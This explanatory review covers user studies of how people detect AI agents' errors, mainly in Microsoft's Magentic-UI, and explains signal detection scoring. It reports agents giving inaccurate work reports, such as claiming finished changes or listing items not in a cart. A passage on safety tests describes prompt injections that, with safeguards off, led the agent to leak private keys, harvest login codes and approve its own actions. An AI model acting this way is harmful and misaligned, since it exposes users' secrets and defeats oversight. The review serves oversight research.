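# How often people catch an AI agent's mistakes: user studies of human-in-the-loop interfaces

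## What an agent's user sees and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or files. While a chatbot mostly answers questions, an agent turns a goal stated in ordinary language into a plan and carries it out, so it can buy a ticket, delete a file or change a company's code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) does not count software that only auto-completes a programmer's typing as an agent.

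*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) traces many of agents' mistakes to a "goal-plan-execution gap". The model can misread the goal when it writes the plan, and its actions can then drift from the plan. The usual safeguard is a human-in-the-loop interface, which lets a person see, approve, correct or take over the agent's work. That person is normally the user who asked for the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this user is both trying to get something done and supervising the system that does it.

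Researchers can measure how well people supervise an AI agent by showing them its work, some of it wrong, and counting how many of the errors they catch. These experiments are easier to follow if you know what is on the screen.

### A hotel booking in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype that Microsoft built for research on how people and agents work together, and its own researchers have run several user studies on it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks it for a hotel room in Lyon for two nights from Friday, with free cancellation, for at most €300 in total.

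If the request is ambiguous, the system first asks a clarifying question. It then shows a plan, a short list of steps in plain language: search a booking site for those dates, choose a well-reviewed room with free cancellation under €300, and book it. The user can edit, add or delete steps, or ask for a new plan. Nothing runs until she accepts the plan. Microsoft calls this co-planning.

Once the run starts, the screen has text on one side and a web browser on the other. In the text, each step of the plan has a banner with a list of single actions under it, such as typing "Lyon" into a search box or clicking on a hotel. When a step is complete, the banner folds up and leaves only a summary, to keep the screen from filling with detail. In the browser, the user can watch the pages live. The interface also saves screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens its screenshot. The user can pause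 the run at any point, type a correction, or take over the browser and then hand it back ("co-tasking").

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses *trace* to mean the whole record the interface gives the user: the plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

Some actions need the user's permission first. Magentic-UI's developers sorted the possible actions into those that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, those that never are, such as scrolling, and those that might be, such as clicking a button. A click can open a photograph or spend €250. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes an option to approve every action. If the user hasn't chosen it, a separate language model determines whether she has to approve an action that might be irreversible. When a request appears,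 she can accept or reject the action.

The agent ends by giving a final answer and any files it has made. The user can check the answer by opening the folded steps or asking follow-up questions. According to Microsoft Research, MagenticLite, the successor to Magentic-UI, still has the chat and browser view and still pauses for approval at logins and irreversible submissions.

In the Lyon example, the agent's final answer is that the room is booked for two nights from Friday for a total of €250, within budget. This is all true, but the hotel offered the room at two rates, €290 with free cancellation and €250 without, and the agent took the cheaper one. The page with the rates had "non-refundable" in small grey type under the price, and the trace includes a screenshot of it.

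This is a *silent error* because no test failed and no warning appeared. If the hotel's site had refused the payment, the user would have seen a red message and known to look closer. Without that message, she has to think to check on her own.

The final answer is also a *self-report*, the agent's closing message about what it did and what resulted. The Lyon self-report is accurate but leaves out the one detail that matters. Other self-reports are wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that closed with "All changes are in place" when part of the task was unfinished. Researchers usually test self-reports by comparing them with evidence of what the agent executed, according to the review of earlier work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

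An ordinary user can try the same comparison with the trace, but the text of a trace can also be wrong. One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

### How a user misses the error

To deal with the Lyon booking, the user has to look at the relevant evidence, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and correct it. She can fail at any step.

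The simplest failure is that the user never looks at the information that would reveal the error. She reads the final answer, opens a screenshot to confirm the hotel's address, checks the dates and the total, and is satisfied. These checks are sensible, and she would seem careful to an observer, but none of them could have exposed the error because the rate page was collapsed inside a finished step.

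Or she opens the rate page to confirm the price, sees that the €250 there matches the final answer, and closes the page without noticing "non-refundable" in plain view.

Even if she notices the word, she may misjudge the cause. She might conclude, for instance, that this hotel has no refundable rooms, and tell the agent to find a different hotel. But the agent had picked the lowest price on the page and ignored the cancellation terms, and it may well do that again at the next hotel.

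Even if she gets the cause right, the correction can still go wrong. The hotel may keep the money if the booking is already paid for. She may also tell the agent to switch to the €290 rate and not check again, so she misses that it made a second booking without cancelling the first.

Studies differ in which of these stages they record. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) follows people through nearly all of them in an experiment with a coding agent. It records whether each person made a check relevant to the task, whether the check produced evidence of the defect, whether the person recognised what the evidence meant, and whether the defect was fixed. Many experiments only ask people whether a result is correct, which measures whether they notice errors but not whether they fix them. The difference matters because an interface could improve the first without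 improving the second.

The user gets three chances to catch an error. Before the run, she can read the plan and change it. During the run, she can watch the actions or read an approval request, and stop a wrong action before it takes effect. After the run, she can check the final answer against the trace or outside evidence, such as the hotel's confirmation email.

Which mistakes the user can catch depends on when she checks. The Lyon plan had no mistakes and mentioned free cancellation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level mistake in the values the agent later enters. In Lyon, the last easy chance to catch the mistake was the approval request before the final click, but a request that showed only the words "Book now" would have given the user nothing to judge. She could also have paused the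 run at any time, but as Passi and Singh put it, a pause button is no help unless the user can tell when to press it. If she checks afterwards, the whole trace is available, but by then the booking is non-refundable.

### How researchers build the experiments

If thirty of a hundred people reviewing the Lyon booking object to it, either the booking was wrong, and thirty people caught the error while seventy missed it, or it was right, and thirty people raised a false alarm. The answers are the same either way, so a study cannot measure detection unless the researchers know whether the work was correct, independently of the participants and of the agent's own account.

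It can be hard to decide what counts as an error. If the user had never mentioned cancellation, it would be unclear whether the €250 rate was an error or a reasonable guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had this problem with a task about how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and participants disagreed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. For their later studies, the researchers took questions from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks with known answers, and updated the answers that had changed since it was created. When the judgement is about values, there may be no fact to look up. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who oversaw an AI assistant for students, argues that somebody must then choose a standard for errors before anyone can describe how well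 overseers detect them.

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble with *planted errors*, mistakes put into the agent's work on purpose. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the coding agent delivered correct code, defective code that passed the automatic checks, or defective code that failed them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), every session contained 18 agent actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went beyond what the agent should have done. Planting lets researchers give different people the same errors, so that differences in the results come from the people or the display. The weakness is that the experimenters chose the errors, and an agent's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

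The alternative is to wait for natural errors. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people use Magentic-UI on real websites and then checked the results by hand. This captured mistakes the agent really makes, but no two participants got quite the same run, and some runs had no errors to catch. As a compromise, the same researchers later recorded real runs and selected some that ended in a wrong answer. These errors were still natural, but the researchers controlled how often they appeared. In the last study, they chose outputs so that half were wrong.

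When runs are selected in advance, participants review finished work. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had given the agent the task and were coming back to it. This suits questions about how people read a trace, and everybody can see the same material, but it cannot show whether someone would have stepped in at the right moment. Testing that requires a live run. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 participants in a live web environment. It looked separately at how often the agent took problematic actions and how often users managed to intervene once such an action was visible. Researchers have less control over a live run because the user's own instructions change what the agent does next.

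*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites that manipulate their visitors, had participants watch a playback of an agent at work. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement.

Some studies also use a *Wizard-of-Oz* set-up, in which people do by hand what the system appears to do by itself. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) had a researcher play the agent for 20 users, who asked it through a chat window to book holiday rentals or shop online. Some of the tasks included errors, and the researchers explained the set-up afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a real agent but wrote the highlights and checklists for their new displays themselves, which let them test the designs before anyone had built software to generate this content. To avoid giving the answers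 away, they had the checklist repeat the trace's claim that the agent had met a requirement, even when that claim was wrong. Still, a person may write a clearer checklist than software would, so results from a handmade display could overstate how well the eventual product would work.

Most of these studies are small, with a dozen to a few dozen people, and people vary a lot in skill and patience. If one group used the old display and another the new one, a few unusually careful participants could decide the result. Many studies therefore use a *within-participant* design, in which each person works under every condition and is compared with themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues analysed 36 participants, who each received two tasks with correct code, two with silent defects and two with visible failures. The researchers varied the order from person to person (counterbalancing) because people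 improve with practice and also get tired.

Counterbalancing spreads those effects evenly across the conditions but does not remove them. A particular problem for research on error catching is that participants who have just encountered an error may start to expect more, and check more carefully than they would at home. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tried to limit this kind of suspicion by not telling participants what the study was about.

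## How experiments score error catching

After an experiment, researchers know which outputs were wrong and which ones each participant rejected. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of outputs the participant judged correctly. But accuracy counts a missed error and a needless objection equally, even though they have very different consequences for someone supervising an agent.

Signal detection theory keeps them apart. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later uses in lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. When a user checks an agent's work, the "signal" is an error, and there are four possible outcomes:

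| | User rejects the output | User accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is correct** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

(Psychologists usually call the last cell a "correct rejection", because the person rightly reports no signal. That name would be confusing here, since the user accepts the output.)

The *detection rate*, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of wrong outputs. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct outputs.

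### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but a correct booking can look odd and a wrong one can look normal. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects any output that looks more suspicious than that.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average wrong output and the average correct one on this scale of suspicion. The *criterion*, c, is the distance of the reviewer's threshold from the midpoint between those two averages. Nobody can observe the impressions themselves, but researchers can estimate both numbers from H and F:

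d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% of it lies below +1 standard deviation, so z(0.84) is about 1. Because the curve is symmetric, z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from placing the average correct output at 0, the average wrong output at d′ and the threshold at k, all in standard deviations. F is the share of correct outputs above the threshold, so z(F) = −k. H is the share of wrong outputs above it, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. The midpoint between the two averages is d′/2, so c = k − d′/2. Substituting for k and d′ gives c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

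A d′ of 0 means the reviewer rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, and so cannot tell them apart. A positive c means she leans towards accepting outputs and needs a lot of evidence before she objects, while a negative c means she leans towards rejecting them.

Suppose reviewers A and B each check 200 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
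| Correct outputs rejected | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
| c | about +0.29 | about −0.29 |

For A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′, the difference between them, is 1.095, and c, minus half their sum, is 0.294. B's z values are 0.842 and −0.253, so its d′ is also 1.095 and its c is −0.294.

Supervisors A and B are equally good at telling wrong work from right, but B objects on weaker evidence. A misses 40 errors and sends back 20 pieces of good work, while B misses 20 errors and sends back 40 good pieces. Their accuracy is the same, so choosing between them depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the errors are non-refundable hotel bookings, B is probably better. If every objection leads to an hour of rework and most errors are trivial, A probably is.

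People with the same sensitivity can also differ in accuracy. A third reviewer who rejected 33 of the wrong outputs and 6 of the correct ones would also have a d′ of about 1.1, but she would be under 64% accurate because her criterion strongly favours accepting. Accuracy also depends on the prevalence of errors. If only 10 of the 200 outputs were wrong, somebody who accepted everything without looking would be 95% accurate.

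*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from an AI, finds that a neutral criterion of zero is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. When the AI is more accurate, it helps to lean towards accepting its advice.

That paper also shows why comparing values of c across studies is risky. It treats accepting the AI's advice as the "yes" response, so a negative c there means that people lean towards accepting, the reverse of the convention used here. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which also reverses what the sign of c means.

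### Why a study needs correct outputs

If every output in a study is wrong, the researchers can measure H but not F. A participant who rejects everything scores 100%. One who rejects 60% might be performing like reviewer A, or might be rejecting outputs at random, with a d′ of 0.

The same gap can make a new display look better than it is. Suppose the detection rate rises from 60% to 80% when users get the new display. If false alarms stay at 20%, d′ rises from 1.10 to 1.68, and users have become better at spotting errors. If false alarms rise from 20% to 40%, d′ stays at 1.10, and the display has only made users more suspicious. A warning reading "this agent makes mistakes" might have had the same effect. Readers also can't distinguish these two cases when a study includes correct outputs but doesn't report how people responded to them.

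*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of this kind in five language models rather than in people. The models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. When a requirement was broken, the models could always see a review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied the trace that came with the recommendation. Without a trace, the models rejected 99% of the wrong recommendations and 39% of the correct ones. With a detailed trace full of claims to have checked everything, they rejected 100% and 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66. The main change was in c, which went from −0.94 to −1.59. If the researchers had tested only wrong recommendations, they would have seen near-perfect detection throughout and missed the increase in rejections of correct ones.

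By the study's calculation, the detailed trace would prevent about 7 missed errors and add about 105 false alarms in 1,000 cases, half of them wrong. The trace is worth having only if a missed error does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

People's criteria can also shift without a change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′). But people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, while those who only got help exploring the evidence had about the same criterion as people working alone. People who knew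 more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Because a "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, the results don't show which way the criterion would shift for people supervising agents.

The remedy depends on which of the two numbers has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually their criterion has changed, and the remedies for that would fail if they were losing sensitivity instead. An agent's user with low sensitivity needs better evidence on the screen or more knowledge of the task, while a user with a badly placed criterion might only need clearer instructions about the consequences of missing an error.

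### What the formulas assume

The formulas for d′ and c assume that wrong outputs vary as much as correct ones in how suspicious they look. This *equal-variance* assumption may not hold for agents, whose errors range from a crash to one wrong digit in a table.

If the equal-variance assumption fails, d′ changes with the reviewer's criterion, although it is meant to be independent of it. Suppose that how wrong an output seems to a reviewer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct outputs, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, she would reject 75% of the wrong outputs and 31% of the correct ones, for a d′ of 1.17. With a threshold of 1.5, she would reject 50% and 7%, for a d′ of 1.50. Her d′ rises only because she rejects fewer outputs, even though her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones hasn't changed.

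*Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they saw a target. The ordinary d′ averaged 29% to 36% higher than measures that allow for unequal variance, and the gap was larger for people who were more reluctant to report a target. The percentages may differ for people reading an agent's trace, but a difference in d′ is less trustworthy when the criterion has also moved a lot.

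A plain accept-or-reject experiment cannot test the assumption because it gives only one pair of H and F. Researchers can get several pairs by asking for a rating, from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong", and calculating H and F at each cut-off. Miyoshi and colleagues showed that response times can serve a similar purpose, since people tend to answer faster when the evidence seems stronger.

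The usual statistics also assume that judgements are independent. Twenty judgements by one person provide less information than one judgement each by twenty people, and someone who notices one error can be more suspicious of the next output. Judgements of the same output can also be dependent, because everyone who sees a very obvious planted error will catch it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues ran every case three times with each model, but treated the three answers as repeated measurements of one case and based their margins of error on the 19 underlying tasks.

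Stanislaw and Todorov warn against calculating one d′ from everyone's combined answers unless the people have similar sensitivity and similar criteria. Pooling provides more data when each person makes few judgements, but it can distort both d′ and c. If one reviewer rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones, and another rejects 98% and 50%, each has a d′ of about 2. Pooled, they reject 74% and 26%, which gives a d′ of only about 1.3. The pooled c is 0, although the first reviewer leans heavily towards accepting and the second leans heavily towards rejecting.

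Researchers can instead calculate d′ for each person and then average, or fit a *multilevel model*, which estimates d′ for the individuals and the group together. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) provides software for both methods and argues for the multilevel one.

If a person catches every error, their d′ can't be calculated because H is 1 and z(1) is infinite. A false alarm rate of 0 causes the same problem. Two corrections are common. The *log-linear* rule adds 0.5 to every person's counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to their counts of wrong and correct outputs. The other rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of wrong outputs for the hit rate and the number of correct outputs for the false alarm rate.

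Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two rules in simulations, where he knew the true d′. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true value, and always underestimated it when it was off. The other rule could be off in either direction. In one extreme case, with 100 trials and an observer strongly biased toward answering "yes", the other rule gave an estimate of 0.56 when the true d′ was 1.

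In a small study, the correction can largely determine d′. If a participant correctly judges two wrong outputs and two correct ones, the log-linear rule gives a hit rate of 0.83, a false-alarm rate of 0.17 and a d′ of 1.93. A participant who correctly judges 50 of each would get about 4.7. So a d′ from a study with a handful of tasks per person isn't comparable with one from a long experiment, and the raw counts are more informative.

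### Time, confidence and correction

*Time to verify* is how long a person takes to decide whether the work is right. It can reveal differences that accuracy doesn't. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who got a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds, with no significant difference in accuracy. A shorter time is good only if people catch as many errors as before, because they can also save time by accepting the work without reading it.

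Researchers in many experiments also ask participants how confident they are in their judgements. Confidence is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the judgements a person makes with 80% confidence are correct. Someone who is 90% confident on average but right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers sometimes use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives a statement and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Giving a statement a 90% chance of being true scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

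Whether confidence drops when a person is wrong also matters, because a user who feels unsure can look again. The language models in *Beyond Accuracy* differed a lot in this. One model's average confidence was 91.3 when it rightly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one. Another's was 94.9 and 94.4, so its confidence gave almost no warning of an error.

The *correction rate* is the share of errors that get fixed. If an agent makes ten errors and the user notices six and fixes three, the detection rate is 60% and the correction rate is 30%. Some researchers might instead divide by the six errors the user noticed and report 50%, so readers need to check the denominator. A full account would also count how often people "correct" work that was right.

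To compare two displays, researchers often report an *effect size*, which expresses a difference relative to how much people vary. To calculate one such measure, *Hedges' g*, they divide the difference between two group averages by the pooled standard deviation, then multiply by about 1 − 3/(4m − 1), where m is the total number of people minus two. The multiplication slightly reduces the result because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect.

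Suppose twelve people use an old display and have an average d′ of 1.1, and twelve others use a new one and average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups. The difference of 0.4 is half a standard deviation, which the small-sample correction reduces to a g of 0.48. That is about a medium effect by a common rule of thumb, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.33 to 1.29, so the new display could be much better than the old one or somewhat worse. Many experiments with agents are about this size, so the interval is often more informative than g itself.

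When each person uses both displays, researchers can calculate g by dividing the average difference in scores between displays by the standard deviation of either the scores or people's changes in score. The two methods can give quite different values from the same data, so researchers have to state which they used.

### How well the theory fits agents

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and that signal detection theory is a good way to study what helps or hinders detection. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. Features of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity, the criterion or both.

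*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds signal detection theory into a wider framework. It describes monitoring as a search for cues, in which the overseer gathers evidence of a problem until there is enough to justify stepping in. Intervention is a separate process that requires, for example, the authority and time to act. Signal detection theory applies mainly to monitoring.

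The four-cell framing suits experiments where people judge finished outputs one at a time. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for instance, used it in two online experiments where people checked information an AI had extracted, and found that the design of the information affected how well they caught errors. An agent's run is harder to fit into this framing.

One difficulty is deciding what to count. If researchers score each step of an agent's run, they have to decide whether an objection at step 9 to an error at step 5 is a late hit or a false alarm. The steps also aren't independent, because one wrong step can cause errors in later ones, and an objection changes what the agent does afterwards.

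Scores for a whole run mean something different from scores for single steps. A user who wrongly objects to only 5% of correct steps would have a 64% chance of interrupting a flawless twenty-step run at least once, assuming the objections are independent. A whole-run score can also credit people with catching errors they never noticed. Someone who rejects the Lyon booking because the hotel is too far from the station would score a hit without noticing that the room was non-refundable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by checking whether each rejection named the requirement that was broken, and 98% did. Experiments with people can make the same check by asking participants what is wrong.

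Errors also differ in severity, but H counts them all equally. A user who catches nine formatting slips and misses one deleted folder has a detection rate of 90%. Researchers can report serious errors separately or weight each miss by the harm it causes, though they then have to choose the weights. The criterion c has a similar problem. A sensible user needs much less evidence to stop a payment than to interrupt a web search, so a single c for the whole run averages over decisions that should have different thresholds.

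The most fundamental problem is that the theory assumes each output is either right or wrong, and that this doesn't change. As the aquarium task showed, it can be hard to settle in advance which outputs are wrong. The answer can also change during the run, because people often work out what they want by looking at what they get. The user in Lyon asked for free cancellation, but when she sees that it costs €40 more, she may decide she'd rather have the cheaper room. If she then accepts a booking without free cancellation, an experimenter who scores it against her original request will record a miss.

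Researchers can keep participants' requirements from changing by giving them a task with fixed requirements, and most do. Participants then check the work against somebody else's wishes, which removes both the advantage real users have when they know what they want and the difficulty they face when they may not know it yet. Researchers could also ask participants after the run whether their requirements changed, and score their decisions against both the old and the new version. That would at least separate errors people overlooked from ones they noticed and accepted.

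## Magentic-UI tested with live runs and naturally occurring errors

In Microsoft's July 2025 paper on Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues report four evaluations: benchmarks of the agent working alone, an experiment in which a language model played the user, simulated attacks, and a study with twelve people. Only the study with people could have measured how well users catch errors, and the paper gives no error counts from it. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported error counts from what they call a formative study, an exploratory study meant to guide the design of later interfaces. About half of the tasks that participants finished with the agent ended in a wrong result.

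### The agent without a user

For the benchmarks, Mozannar and colleagues removed the user from the system and let every action go through without approval. They ran four sets of tasks in April and May 2025.

| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Tasks scored | Magentic-UI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that may need browsing, files or code | 300 | 42.5% | 92% |
| AssistantBench | Questions that need long web searches | 181 | 27.6% | no figure |
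| WebVoyager | Tasks on 15 live websites | 643 | 82.2% | no figure |
| WebGames | Browser puzzles | 53 | 45.5% | 95.7% |

These scores give an idea of how much an overseer would have had to catch, though they don't measure oversight itself. On GAIA, more than half of the agent's answers were wrong. Agents have improved a lot since. The top entry on GAIA's public leaderboard, from June 2026, scores 93.4%. Microsoft's Fara1.5-27B browser model completes more than 90% of the 300 tasks in another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, according to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*.

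Failed WebVoyager runs also tended to take longer than successful ones, which a user could notice without opening the trace. The median failed run took 237 seconds, compared with 114 for the median successful run, probably because the agent was trying several approaches. A long run may deserve a closer look, though a short one can be wrong too.

In WebGames, a password appears when the agent solves the puzzle, so the agent can tell when it has failed and try again. It made a new plan in 53% of these tasks, close to its failure rate. Most web tasks have no such signal, so the agent has to judge for itself whether it has finished, and it can give a wrong answer without warning.

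### A simulated user with inside knowledge

Mozannar and colleagues then tested whether help from a user would raise the agent's score. They ran 162 GAIA tasks with a second language model acting as the user. This simulated user could comment on the plan, help if the agent got stuck and asked, and answer the question itself if the agent finished without an answer. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

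Working alone, the agent got 30.3% of the tasks right. It got 42.6% right with a simulated user that ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that ran on GPT-4o, as the agent did, but had the human-written solution plan that comes with each GAIA question. The agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the o4-mini user and 10% with the user that had the plan.

The researchers call this a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time, not only when asked. But that assumes the real user realises when to step in and knows as much as the simulated one, which had a written solution that few people have when they delegate a task.

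The written solutions also often contained the answer. The researchers instructed the simulated user to guide the agent without revealing the answer, and it did so in only 6% of the tasks in which the agent produced a final answer. In another 18% of tasks, though, the system relied on the simulated user for the final answer. Some of the 21.6-percentage-point improvement may therefore come from the simulated user, a model that had the solution, answering the question itself.

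The main limitation for studying error catching is that the simulated user never had to check a finished answer, so any wrong answer the agent returned went uncorrected. The experiment estimates how much extra knowledge helps an agent that asks for it, but provides no evidence about whether people notice errors.

Researchers could ask a simulated user to check finished work, but it might not behave as people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of the same airline and retail service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with the models. People gave less information at the start and used more accusing language. GPT-4o politely switched to another approach in 19.1% of turns, and people in 8.4%. These language measures are word counts over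 whole conversations, so they don't isolate what happens right after an error, but they suggest that simulated users push back less.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user, and that simulated users exposed different failures than real users did. Simulators are also hard to vet. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user favour one agent in its feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three sets of tests for simulators did not detect the bias.

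### Attacks that ended in a request for approval

The safety tests covered 24 scenarios. In some, the prompt contained a risky request, such as reading a private key. Others used a deceptive website, such as one with a fake Chrome update, or placed malicious instructions in a page or file that the agent had to summarise (a *prompt injection*). None of the attacks worked with Magentic-UI's default settings. When the researchers switched off the safeguards, prompt injections got the agent to send out private keys, search email for one-time login codes, and log in to its own interface to approve its own actions.

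In at least 14 of the 24 scenarios, the agent stopped to ask for permission or to have a new plan approved. The tests show that a user would have been asked to decide, but not whether she would have decided correctly. She was also protected by the agent's isolated environment, which did not contain her files or passwords, so even an attack she approved could not have reached them.

### Twelve people and three tasks at once

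The 2025 user study and the 2026 formative study appear to describe the same sessions, since the tasks, participant numbers and many quotations match. They should count as one body of evidence.

The twelve participants worked at a large technology firm. All had some familiarity with agents, and half had used a computer-use agent in the previous 30 days, but none had used Magentic-UI. After a demonstration and a practice task, they ran three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart, save an alphabetical list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They thought aloud as they worked and were interviewed afterwards. Each session lasted an hour.

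The researchers planted no errors and let participants edit the plan, step in and try again as often as they liked. If a participant changed the goal after seeing a final answer, the researchers scored the new version separately, so they counted attempts rather than people.

| | Pizza order | Recipe list | Aquarium prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptable, though not the expected answer | – | 4 | – |
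| Wrong | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Unfinished (time or technical problems) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 were wrong. Despite many undetected errors, the participants gave Magentic-UI a fairly good average of 74.6 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Nine of the twelve agreed that it was easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it often.

In the one wrong pizza order, mentioned earlier, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items while the cart held two. Magentic-UI can ask for approval before it adds an item to a cart, but approval alone would not have ensured a correct order, because the user would still have had to check that the item was in the cart. Six participants thought even this request was unnecessary because filling a cart seemed low-risk.

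For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although the heading was visible on the page. An omission like this is hard to spot in the finished file because every recipe in it may be right, and the user has to know or find out what else should be there.

### The aquarium calculation

The family in the aquarium task has two adults, a child of five and a child of two, and plans to visit four times in a year. The Seattle Aquarium admits children aged three and under free, so only the five-year-old needs a youth ticket. If ticket prices were fixed, the calculation would be:

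saving = 4 × (2A + Y) − M

Here A is the price of an adult ticket, Y the price of a youth ticket and M the cost of the annual passes.

In six of the runs, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Each dollar of error in the estimate changes the saving by four dollars, so a guess that is $5 too high makes the passes look $20 better than they are. The arithmetic can still be correct and the total plausible, so a user who checks only those two things has no reason to object.

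Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three reached the right answer. For this one error, the detection rate was 50% and the correction rate was zero, so measuring only detection would have overstated how well participants handled it.

Part of the difficulty was that Y has no single value. The Seattle Aquarium prices tickets by date, based on expected attendance, and buying further ahead is usually cheaper. The formula therefore needs prices for four days, but the task did not specify which days. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different rule for choosing among the prices. Even a clear correction could fail. Mozannar and colleagues mention that a participant told the agent to use a weekend price and it used Monday's.

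The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants found out, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent did not fulfil both requests.

The agent's assumption about residency seems to have come from the layout of the website. On the aquarium's site, visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently treated her as a resident. The user had not told it where she lived in either case. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count such default choices as errors unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter scorer might have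 found errors in more of the results.

### How the participants checked

Four participants focused on the final result rather than the trace. Four others checked the details only if something in the output looked wrong. One of them said they started with the summary and compared it with the screenshots if they saw signs of a mistake.

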